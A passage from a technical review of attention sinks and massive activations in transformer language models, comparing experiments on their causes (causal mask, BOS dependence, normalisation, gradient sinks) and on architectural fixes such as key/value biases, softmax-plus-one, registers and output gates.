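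*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the first token's special status to the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, rather than to rotary position embeddings (RoPE). The researchers tested both explanations on five trained models, using 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens without a BOS token. To test position, they computed the first token's key as if it stood at a random later position. To test the mask, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer, as the first token must.

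| Model | First token, normal | First token, wrong position | 16th token, normal | 16th token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 93.1% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

The figures are sink rates for the token named in each column. The wrong position made almost no difference in the first four models, while isolating the 16th token turned it into a strong sink. Li and colleagues had already found that isolating one token in LLaMA2-7B makes it a sink, and these results extend that finding to more models. Isolating the token only in layers 1 to 3 produced at least 90% of the full effect, while isolating it only in middle or late layers produced almost none. This fits the timing of massive activations,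 which form in early layers.

Kiya and colleagues argue that isolation matters because it makes the attention output a single value vector instead of a mixture of several. They tested this with texts that repeat one token 64 times, so that no position has different values to mix. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position then had massive activations and attention spread across all of them, so no single token was a sink. When they inserted one different token near the start, the sink returned to the first token. The effect was similar in LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B, weaker in Mistral-7B, and almost absent in Pythia-1B, where the first-token sink rate never rose above 0.6%.

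Gu and colleagues' experiments with sliding-window attention, where each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, fit this account. The first token of the text was still a sink for tokens whose windows included it, but the first token in later windows was not a sink. It could attend to earlier tokens when the model processed it, so its vector already mixed their information with its own.

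The causal-mask account has limits. In 64-token texts, changing a key's position barely rotates the slowest pairs of entries, which are the pairs a constant key depends on in long texts. Kiya and colleagues also changed only the key's position, not the queries, and they don't claim to have ruled out position encoding entirely. More importantly, they studied trained models, so their results show how a trained network detects its first token but not why training produced a mechanism that responds to it.

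Training can also teach a model to use particular tokens as sinks. When Kiya and colleagues moved BOS to 16th place in Mistral-7B's input, 63.8% of heads used it as a sink, while 16.8% used the token now in first place. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar result for the end-of-text marker. In its standard model, a sink formed at the first position when the text contained no marker, but an inserted marker became the strongest sink in 88–95% of tests.

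Barbero and colleagues traced this dependence on BOS to training. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, some with BOS always first and some without it. The models trained without BOS formed a sink on whatever token came first, with a sink rate of about 65%. With BOS always first, the rate was 90.8%, but when they removed BOS at test time, it dropped to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This may be why Mistral-7B has almost no sinks without BOS. Peng and colleagues suggested that its sliding-window attention was the reason, but a model trained with BOS always first could behave the same way with ordinary attention.

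### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues propose that attention sinks help a model by limiting over-mixing, in which tokens that started out different end up with nearly the same vector. Every attention layer averages information from several tokens, and repeating this over many layers can make their vectors more alike. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or non-linear functions, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth.

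Their argument uses a bound on sensitivity, meaning how much the final vector of token $j$ can change when the initial vector of an earlier token $i$ changes slightly. Write $h_i^{(0)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start and $h_j^{(L)}$ for the vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers. Then

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar A^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\,\bar A^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}}\cdots \bar A^{(1)}_{k_1,i}, \qquad \bar A_{j,i} = \sum_{h} A^{h}_{j,i} + \delta_{ji}$$

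$C$ is the most by which any layer can magnify a change, apart from its attention weights. The sum runs over all the paths by which information can travel from $i$ to $j$, one step per layer. At each step it either moves to a later token through attention or stays where it is through the residual stream. That second option is the term $\delta_{ji}$, which is one if $j=i$ and zero otherwise. (The theorem as printed divides this term by the number of heads, but the proof gives the version here.)

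Suppose every head gives BOS 90% of its attention and splits the other 10% among the remaining tokens in the same proportions as before. A path that moves between tokens once then contributes a tenth as much to the bound, and a path that moves twice contributes a hundredth as much. The attention on BOS adds no path from $i$ to $j$, because BOS can't attend to token $i$ and so carries no information from it. A sink therefore most strongly suppresses paths that move between tokens many times.

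The bound has limitations, some of which Barbero and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes which tokens attend to it. It is also only an upper limit, so a smaller bound doesn't guarantee lower sensitivity.

Barbero and colleagues use the bound to predict stronger sinks in models that are larger or trained on longer texts. The first prediction follows fairly naturally, since more heads and layers increase the bound. The second doesn't. With $H$ heads, each row of $\bar A$ sums to $H+1$ however long the text is, so the bound added up over all starting tokens is always

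$$C^L (H+1)^L$$

In a longer text, the same total attention spreads over more tokens, and a sink moves most of it to BOS, which is the same in every text. The prediction about longer texts needs a separate argument, which rests on a proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention can't stay sharply focused once a text is long enough.

To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare twice, changing "greatest writer" to "best writer" the second time, and compared the model's internal vectors at every layer. With BOS at the start of the text, the change had a limited effect on later tokens. Without BOS, it spread much further, and the attention maps in the paper were smoother.

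The experiment used one pair of texts, and removing BOS may do more than remove a sink. If Gemma 7B learned to depend on BOS as the paper's own small models did, removing it would badly damage the model, and changes could then spread widely for reasons other than the missing sink.

The evidence on model size comes from tests of the Llama 3.1 family on 170 texts. A head counted as a sink only if its average attention to BOS exceeded 0.8, a much stricter threshold than the usual 0.3.

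| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

Barbero and colleagues also write that, in the largest model, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to BOS. The 78.3% in the table is instead the share of heads that give BOS more than 0.8 of their attention. With that share of heads, BOS would receive between 63% and 96% of all attention, so the two figures are compatible, but neither implies the other. The 78.3% is better supported, because for details of the attention figure they point to the section that reports the share of heads.

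The Llama results agree with the prediction, but three models from one family are limited evidence. Gu and colleagues compared five families at the usual threshold of 0.3 and found that larger models had more sinks only in the Pythia family. A trend may be visible only at the stricter threshold, since nearly every head in a large LLaMA model already exceeds 0.3.

Context length is easier to test because it can be varied without changing the model. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on 5 billion tokens each, varying the length of the training texts between models. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks. The sink rate rose with text length and then levelled off, while validation losses stayed comparable.

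### Predicting from nearby words

Sun, Canziani and colleagues link attention sinks to short contexts. They observed that sink heads mostly attend to tokens close to the one being processed. They argue that a head that needs only the last few tokens still has to distribute its attention over all the text so far, and that attending to the first token is an easy way to ignore other distant tokens.

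The softmax formula limits what a sink can do here. If $s_{i,j}$ is the attention logit between tokens $i$ and $j$, the ratio between the shares of two tokens is

$$\frac{A_{i,j}}{A_{i,k}} = e^{\,s_{i,j}-s_{i,k}}$$

and the sink doesn't appear in it. A strong sink reduces the shares of a nearby token and a distant one by the same factor, so it can't make a head prefer nearby words. The head's queries and keys must already do that. What the sink can do is silence the head when no nearby word matches, so that thousands of weak distant matches don't add up to a large output. That makes this explanation a special case of the off switch.

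The test changed which positions counted towards the training loss. In the standard run, the model learned from its predictions at every position from 1 to 4,096. In other runs, predictions at early positions didn't count, so the model learned only from predictions that had a long text before them.

| Positions in the loss | Sink rate | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 | 5,411 |
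| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (standard) | 46.0% | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 | 30,634 |

The sink rate fell from 46% to between 1% and 13% when short contexts were excluded from the loss. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that most sinks exist to help with short-context prediction.

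These results conflict with the over-mixing account in two ways. Barbero and colleagues expect more sinks with longer contexts, but here the sink rate hardly changed when the maximum context length rose from 256 to 4,096 tokens. They also saw the rate level off, and this much larger model, with 20 times as much training data, may have reached that point earlier. The second conflict is harder to explain. If sinks protect against over-mixing in long texts, models that learn only from long-context predictions should need them most, but the models trained this way had the fewest.

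However, these experiments measured the sink rate on 64-token texts. In the last four runs, the loss ignored every prediction at those positions, so training put little pressure on the models to develop useful attention patterns there. Heads might still use a sink heavily from position 1,024 onwards, where the loss applies, which this measurement would miss. The very large activations in three of those four runs show that the models still learned to treat some tokens differently. Measuring attention from later positions in the same models would show whether the heads use a sink there.

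The perplexity figures also don't settle whether sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts, as Barbero and colleagues claim. The model whose loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096 matched the standard model's perplexity of 10.1, which seems to contradict the claim. But if its perplexity was measured only on those positions, its test was easier, because later words are easier to predict with more text before them.

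The sliding-window experiments don't distinguish between the two accounts either. Gu and colleagues found no sinks when the window was small, but a head with a small window has both few tokens to mix and few distant tokens to ignore.

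## Do massive activations cause attention sinks?

Sun, Chen and colleagues, who named massive activations in 2024, argued that these large values cause attention to concentrate. Later work supplied a mechanism, in which normalisation turns a token carrying the values into a nearly constant key. If massive activations do cause sinks, removing the values from a trained model should remove its sinks, and a model that can't develop such values during training should have none. The first prediction holds in only some models, and the second fails in the retraining experiments below.

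### Removing the values from trained models

Li ran the same intervention on GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. Between all blocks of each model, he set the three dimensions with the largest massive activations to either zero or the layer's median value. As a control, he did the same to three random dimensions. The table gives the average attention to the BOS token and the prediction loss, before and after.

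| Model | Clamped dimensions | Attention to BOS | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 138, 378, 447 | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 130, 357, 966 | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

Clamping random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. In Llama-3-8B, the clamp that removed the sink barely changed how much tokens attended to themselves and to the previous token. The freed attention spread over many tokens, as the entropy of a typical row of the attention map rose from 1.37 to 3.84, equivalent to going from about 4 equally attended tokens to about 47.

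Li calls the clamp's effect on Llama "surgical", which is true of the attention map, but the clamp also badly damaged the model's predictions. The clamped model's loss was 14.1, worse than the 11.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among Llama 3's 128,256 tokens. This damage might itself explain why the sinks disappeared, but that is less likely because the clamp also severely damaged GPT-2 and Pythia, and their sinks survived.

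Li also compared the layers where the two phenomena begin, taking the largest jump in each as its onset. Massive activations began two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. This counts against the idea he set out to test, that the attention pattern produces massive activations as a burst. It gives the early view little support, however, because massive activations come first in GPT-2, where the sink doesn't depend on them, and appear in the same layer as the sink in Llama, where it does.

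Li concludes that the mechanism is "architecture-conditional". Models with RMSNorm and full rotary position embeddings send the sink signal through a few dimensions that an experimenter can block, while models with LayerNorm produce sinks some other way. The models clearly differ, but the cause is unclear because the two LayerNorm models, GPT-2 and Pythia, are also much smaller than Llama-3-8B and encode position differently. They could also rely on dimensions outside the top three, and Li used only eight text sequences.

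Pythia-410m shows some sign of that redundancy. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, removed its largest dimensions at training step 16,000 of 143,000. Removing one lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, and removing the top three together lowered it by 0.08. The three dimensions therefore strengthened the sink a little at that stage, but Li found that attention to BOS in the finished model was slightly higher without them.

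### Training models that can't build them

A trained model's weights have been fitted to its massive activations, so testing whether sinks need massive activations at all requires retraining. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch with different normalisation and feed-forward designs, keeping everything else fixed.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
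|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (pre-norm, SwiGLU) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| *Normalisation changed* | | | |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with query-key normalisation | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| *Feed-forward block changed* | | | |
| GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers instead | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

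Sandwich normalisation adds a second normalisation after each block:

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)))$$

In a model of width 4,096, a normalised vector has length 64. Leaving aside the learned scaling factors, one block can therefore add at most 64 to any dimension, and a value of 3,818 would need about 60 blocks all pushing the same way. The query-key variant normalises only the queries and keys on the input side. DynamicTanh removes vector-wide normalisation altogether and squashes each value separately:

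$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned.

In all three designs, the largest activation fell by a factor of 7 or more, the sink rate stayed between 42% and 61%, and perplexity was no worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations aren't necessary for sinks.

The sandwich result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because normalisation depends on how large a value is relative to the rest of the vector. If one dimension holds 520 and the other 4,095 each hold 0.2, the large value still accounts for 99.9% of the squared length. After the input normalisation, that token would still be a nearly constant vector and could still become a sink in the usual way. The paper doesn't give the typical size of an activation in these models, so it isn't possible to say whether this happened.

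DynamicTanh is the cleaner test because it transforms each value separately. Under RMSNorm, a value of 2,500 makes every other value in the vector tiny. Under DynamicTanh with $\alpha = 0.5$, the 2,500 becomes 1 (before $\gamma$ and $\beta$) and a 0.2 elsewhere becomes 0.1, as it would without the large value. A massive activation therefore can't produce a constant key by shrinking the rest of the vector. This model nevertheless had the highest sink rate of the four normalisation designs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not trace how its heads come to favour the first token.

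The feed-forward results also show that larger activations don't necessarily mean more sinks. Of the four designs, the one that replaced feed-forward blocks with attention layers had the smallest activations and the highest sink rate. All three alternatives to SwiGLU had more sinks than it did, including the linear version, which predicts text much worse.

Larger activations don't bring more sinks either. The models trained without weight decay, or only on long-context predictions, had larger activations than the standard model but fewer sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiment with head size is the main case where both fell together. The model with 8 dimensions per head had hardly any sinks, and its largest activation was only 291. That experiment changed the attention heads but not the feed-forward blocks, which suggests that massive activations grow partly because heads can use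 them.

### Is suppressing them free?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that suppressing massive activations does not hurt performance, but Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found a large drop. They trained models with two billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. With DynamicTanh, training diverged at a learning rate of 0.001 and converged only at 0.0005, the lowest they tried. The final loss was then 2.216, which is 0.252 above the standard model's 1.964 and makes perplexity about 29% higher. (The paper prints the gap as 0.259, which is measured from a different baseline.)

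The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003, which is lower than any rate Qiu and colleagues tested and may be low enough for DynamicTanh to train well. This is only a guess, because learning rates aren't exactly comparable across training set-ups.

Qiu and colleagues also capped the residual stream during training. With a cap of 100 or lower, the standard model diverged early. With a cap of 1,000, it trained with frequent spikes in the loss and finished 0.006 worse. When they added a learned gate to the attention blocks, the model finished training even with a cap of 10, and was only 0.003 worse. How much capping harms training therefore depends on whether the model has some other way to adjust how much its attention blocks contribute.

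Their experiment with the feed-forward block supports the same conclusion. They replaced the SiLU function in SwiGLU with a sigmoid, whose output never exceeds 1. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300, and the loss rose by 0.011. In models with the attention gate, the same change did no harm.

### Outliers as a volume control

Qiu and colleagues propose that outliers work together with normalisation to rescale everything else, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. In softmax, a sink's high score lowers every other token's share of attention, and in RMSNorm, a huge value in one dimension shrinks all the others. A model can therefore scale a token's ordinary content up or down by changing one number.

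If the outlier only rescales the rest of the vector, it should contribute little itself. Qiu and colleagues found this pattern in what they call residual sinks, which are fixed dimensions with large values on most tokens. (These correspond to the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues described, not to massive activations.) In one model, dimension 304 was a residual sink, and the learned factor by which RMSNorm multiplies that dimension fell as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most other dimensions. The large value shrinks the rest of the vector during normalization, and the small factor then nearly removes the large value.

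The account fits massive activations less well. The key of a sink token consists almost entirely of its massive dimensions, so muting them would remove the signal that heads respond to. Massive activations and residual sinks also respond differently to linear attention, a variant without softmax. With it, the largest activation in Qiu and colleagues' models fell from 6,000 to 510 and massive activations disappeared, but residual sinks remained. Both can still occur in the same dimension. In Qwen3-235B, dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also unusually large on most other tokens.

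The paper leaves open why training needs this rescaling. Its linear-attention model reached a lower loss than the standard model (1.933 against 1.964) without massive activations, which complicates the claim that they are essential.

### Gradient sinks

A different explanation starts from how training adjusts the weights. The training algorithm works backwards from the loss and computes a gradient for each internal value, which measures how the loss would change if that value changed slightly. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that attention weights route these gradients backwards just as they route information forwards. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient that reaches the value vector of token $s$ is

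$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L = \sum_{t\ge s} A_{t,s}\,g_t$$

The sum runs over every token that attends to $s$. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a sink that receives 90% of each token's attention has weights that add up to about 1,840, while the average total per token is 1. The sink's gradient becomes very large if the later tokens' gradients point in similar directions, but it grows only with the square root of the text length if those gradients are unrelated. Chen and colleagues call this concentration of gradient a gradient sink.

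They measured the gradient at the normalised input to the attention blocks, comparing the first token with the next 31. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times larger, both in models they trained themselves and in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. For the released models, they computed gradients on a test batch because the original training gradients aren't available.

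Massive activations counteract the build-up. For a vector $x$ with root-mean-square size $\mathrm{rms}(x) = \lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, the gradient that passes back through RMSNorm satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal L\rVert \le \frac{\gamma_{\max}}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\lVert g_y\rVert$$

where $g_y$ is the gradient on the output side and $\gamma_{\max}$ the largest learned scaling factor. The vector used earlier, with values of 2,500 and −1,500, has an rms of 45.6, against 0.2 for an ordinary token. The upper limit on its gradient is therefore about 230 times lower, enough to offset an excess of 10 to 100. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in their own models. Gradients inside the attention branch were largest at the first token, normalisation shrank them most there, and the size of the gradient in the residual stream hardly changed.

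On this view, sinks cause massive activations, even though the activations appear in an early layer and most sinks form in later ones. This is possible because gradients travel from later layers to earlier ones during training, so a sink in layer 20 can change the weights of a feed-forward block in layer 2.

Shrinking the gradients by another route should leave sinks in place and reduce massive activations. Chen and colleagues tested this prediction with V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradients flowing back along the value path, in models of up to one billion parameters. Sinks remained, and massive activations shrank substantially. V-scale also makes the value vectors smaller, which could have caused this result. They therefore added a control that acts only on the backward pass, and it had the same effect.

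This is the best evidence that sinks help to produce massive activations during training. The models are small by current standards and all follow the LLaMA design, so it is unknown whether V-scale would limit the values in a much larger model. The inequality also can't explain why the values stop growing, as McClendon and colleagues point out. It gives the minimum rms needed to hold the gradient below a given level, but no penalty for exceeding that minimum.

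### Birth, growth and consolidation

McClendon and colleagues tracked massive activations through training in the public Pythia checkpoints and in their own models, which had 51 to 380 million parameters. They describe three stages.

Which dimensions become massive, such as 130, 357 or 966, depends on the random seed. Three Pythia-410m models trained with different seeds had no massive dimension in common among their top three. In the default run, the dimensions that ended up massive were the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. Two independent runs would be unlikely to settle on the same dimension, which strengthens the inference that Mixtral began as a copy of Mistral.

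In the second stage the values grow until weight decay stops them. At every step the optimiser moves the weights $w$ that write a massive activation in the direction that reduces the loss, and weight decay pulls them back towards zero in proportion to their size and to a coefficient $\lambda$. McClendon and colleagues infer that the outward push weakens as $1/m$, where $m$ is the size of the activation. Relative to the weights, which grow in proportion to $m$, the push is then $c/m^2$ for some constant $c$, and growth ends when

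$$\frac{c}{m^2} = \lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

Under the $1/m$ rule, quadrupling the weight decay $\lambda$ would halve the peak. The rule was fitted to a sweep of $\lambda$ values, so that sweep can't also test it, but a separate measurement supports it. A push of $c/m$ implies that the weights grow with the square root of training time before the peak, and they did.

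In the third stage, the large values concentrate in fewer dimensions. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three dimensions' share of the first token's squared length in Pythia-410m rose from 55% to 99%, mainly because the values in the other dimensions shrank. McClendon and colleagues could not find what determines which dimensions stay large.

In the paper's model, the optimiser drives the growth and weight decay opposes it, so less decay should give larger values, even though the subtitle calls the growth "weight-decay-driven". This agrees with the results of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who measured 12,275 without weight decay and 3,818 with it. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula has no peak, and in the sweep the values were still growing when training ended.

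The direct test is weaker than the abstract suggests. McClendon and colleagues took a model near its peak and continued training with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay and fell by 11% with it, but the massive activation was noisier and levelled off. During the decline, the weights that produce the massive activation grew from a length of 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation fell by about a fifth, so weight decay doesn't lower the activation simply by shrinking those weights. The paper doesn't establish what else made them produce less.

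When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled their training data, the sink rate rose but the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. A rise followed by a decline may also explain this drop. Normalisation makes the exact size of the activation almost irrelevant to the sink, so it can fall a long way before any head is affected. The result conflicts with the early view, under which halving the activation should not have strengthened the sinks.

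### Different jobs

Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that massive activations act globally, as implicit parameters available to every later block, while attention sinks act locally, by controlling how much an individual head adds.

Li's measurements help to show which of the two limits mixing between tokens. Suppose a head gives BOS a share $p$ of every token's attention and distributes the rest according to some pattern $B$. With $P$ for the matrix that sends all attention to BOS, the head's attention matrix is

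$$A = pP + (1-p)B, \qquad A - P = (1-p)(B-P)$$

The difference $A-P$ contains everything the head moves between tokens, except what it moves from BOS. Li showed that this part becomes $(A-P)^k$ after $A$ is applied $k$ times, so a sink weakens it at every step, much as in Barbero and colleagues' bound. To measure the limit in real heads, he used the Kreiss constant, which indicates how large $(A-P)^k$ can get at any step. Low values mean that little passes between tokens.

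In Llama-3-8B, clamping the massive dimensions raised this number from 1.41 to 7.44, about the same as for attention maps with shuffled entries. In GPT-2 it rose only from 1.94 to 2.40, and in Pythia it fell from 1.63 to 1.14. The limit on mixing disappeared only in Llama-3-8B, which was also the only model to lose its sink. The sink therefore causes the limit, and massive activations affect mixing only where the sink depends on them. This applies only to attention, because Li's calculation leaves out the value matrices and the feed-forward blocks.

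### Two meanings of "cause"

The clamping and retraining experiments test different things. Clamping tests whether the sink in a trained model disappears when the massive activations are removed and the weights stay the same. In Llama-3-8B the sink disappears, though the clamped model no longer works. The sink remains in GPT-2 and Pythia, at least when the top three dimensions are clamped.

The DynamicTanh model shows that training still produces attention sinks when the architecture can't produce massive activations. This doesn't conflict with the Llama result. The key matrices in Llama's heads are fitted to a vector with a few huge values, so the heads have no other cue to use when those values vanish. A model trained without massive activations fits its heads to a different cue.

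The V-scale result also shows that sinks can help cause massive activations during training, even in a model whose trained heads depend on those activations. The two can sustain each other because a massive activation gives heads an easy target, more attention to that target sends more gradient back to it, and a larger activation limits that gradient.

McClendon and colleagues argue that suppressing individual dimensions may be futile because the sink would re-form on others. They cite their runs with different seeds as confirmation, but those runs show only that separately trained models use different dimensions, which doesn't establish that one model would switch. They came closer to testing this when they zeroed the weights that write a massive activation in the 51-million-parameter model and continued training for a few hundred steps, after which the activation began to re-form. A stricter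 test would keep the dimensions of a trained Llama clamped while training continued. If the sinks came back without those dimensions, the dependence that Li found would be specific to that set of weights, and further training could undo it.

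## What changes in models built to avoid them?

Clamping removes a model's massive activations without replacing their function. A fairer test is to build a replacement into the architecture and train the model from scratch. If training produces sinks and massive activations as a workaround, they should disappear once the model has a part designed for the same job. Some replacements supply a constant for heads to attend to, which can remove massive activations but leaves attention concentrated. Others let a head reduce its own output, which can remove both the massive activations and the concentrated attention.

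### Key and value biases

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave every head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$, and appended them to the keys and values that the head computes from the text:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\, k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

With these biases, each head has its own extra token, which is not part of the text and is used only to compute that head's output. The head stores a constant key for this token instead of computing one from the first token's vector. In a model the size of LLaMA2-7B, the biases would add 262,144 numbers, about 0.004% of the weights.

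"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three versions of GPT-2: the standard one, one trained with a dedicated sink token in front of every text, and one trained with an extra learned key and value in each attention head. All three performed equally well at the end of training, but only the version with the extra keys and values had no massive activations. The sink token didn't prevent them, probably because it passes through the same blocks as any other token, so the model still has to make its vector stand out.

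Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), with mixed results. In GPT-2, trained on 50 billion tokens, the biases again shrank the largest activations. But throughout training, the model scored lower on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. The researchers then trained one-billion-parameter LLaMA models on 100 billion tokens with the biases and with several other changes. One of these, target variance rescaling, rescales the weights during training to keep their variance near a chosen level. Accuracy is the average over seven tests.

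| Change to LLaMA-1B | Largest activation | Median | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Key and value biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| DynamicTanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Biases and rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| DynamicTanh and rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

Owen and colleagues count the biases alone as a failure in LLaMA-1B because the largest value didn't fall. But the definition they use requires a massive activation to be at least 1,000 times the median, and the largest value with the biases is 1,512, only 488 times the median of 3.1. With rescaling alone, the largest value is about six times smaller, at 235, but it still counts as massive because it is 1,175 times the median of 0.2. I would trust the raw magnitudes here more than the verdicts on whether each method worked.

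Attention stayed concentrated in every version. In GPT-2, much of it went to the extra key, as intended. In LLaMA-1B, the extra key attracted attention only from layer 3 to layer 6, after which attention concentrated on BOS again. Nobody has explained why the same formula works in one architecture but not the other.

### Adding one to the denominator

Evan Miller proposed a smaller change in a 2023 blog post, "Attention Is Off By One". It adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

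$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{1+\sum_m e^{s_{i,m}}}$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator lets the attention weights on real tokens sum to less than one. The added 1 acts like an invisible token whose logit and value vector are both zero. If none of 99 tokens is relevant to a head, the head can give each a logit of −6.8. The invisible token then receives 90% of the attention and adds nothing to the head's output.

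GPT-2's key bias, which adds the same number $t_i$ to every score in a row, cancels out in an ordinary softmax but not with the added 1. Writing $s_{i,j} = c_{i,j} + t_i$ gives

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{c_{i,j}}}{e^{-t_i}+\sum_m e^{c_{i,m}}}$$

so $-t_i$ becomes the logit of the invisible token, and the head can set it differently for each attending token. A head with a key bias would therefore act like a head with an extra learned key and a zero value. Gu and colleagues' small models moved their sinks onto exactly such a key without predicting worse. LLaMA heads have no key bias, so they would have to get $t_i$ from some component that all their keys share.

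### Registers in image models

In image models without registers, massive activations appear on image patches that vary from one image to the next. Registers are extra tokens that Timothée Darcet and co-workers introduced in 2023. Training with them made the attention maps smoother, and DINOv2 trained with registers did better on downstream tasks than the original.

Adding registers moves massive activations to an extra token without removing them, as adding a sink token does in GPT-2. In the largest DINOv2 model, they all occur on one register. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that this register also received most of the classification token's attention in the last layer.

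Researchers disagree about whether registers collect information about the whole image, as Darcet and co-workers proposed, or hold a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues favour the constant, because replacing the registers with their averages barely affected classification. A register with a fixed vector produces a fixed key and a fixed value in each head, so on their reading a model with registers is equivalent to one with $k'$ and $v'$. They tested only classification, though. Registers can attend to every patch, so they might hold information that isn't needed for classification but is useful for tasks that require detail about each part of the image, such as outlining objects.

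Not every image model has massive activations to begin with. Sun, Chen and colleagues found none in the large MAE model, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. It has a single dimension that is large on all tokens, which is closer to an outlier feature.

### A BOS vector that the model doesn't have to build

The researcher who followed dimension 447 through GPT-2 also tried a modified model that overwrites the BOS token's residual stream after each block's feed-forward step. The replacement is a learned vector of 768 numbers, different for each block. The original BOS vector is the same for every text, so the override loses no information. It only removes the need for the feed-forward weights, which all tokens share, to produce an extreme vector for one token.

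In the retrained model, the BOS values stayed between about −3 and 3, whereas they reach 3,000 in standard GPT-2. BOS still attracted substantial attention. The learned vectors were sparse, so after normalisation they were much like the usual ones.

It is hard to tell from these runs how much the override hurts performance. The override model reached a loss below 3 within 14 billion tokens, while the standard models in the same set-up collapsed at around 8 billion, possibly because of a bug. In runs that started from GPT-2's released weights, the two versions had similar losses.

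### Gates on the attention output

Every substitute so far leaves the softmax or something attached to it to decide how much a head contributes. In 2025 Zihan Qiu, who also led the later work on outlier-driven rescaling, and co-workers added a separate control. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, it sits on the attention output, after the head has averaged the values:

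$$o_i' = g_i \odot o_i, \qquad g_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_g h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the attending token's current vector, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and each entry of $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The gate scales down the head's output directly. A sink also reduces the output, by absorbing part of the attention, so a head with a gate no longer needs one.

The main test used a model with 15 billion parameters.

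| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On the output, separate for each head | 4.8% | 94 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values only | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the output, independent of the input | 36.4% | 471 |

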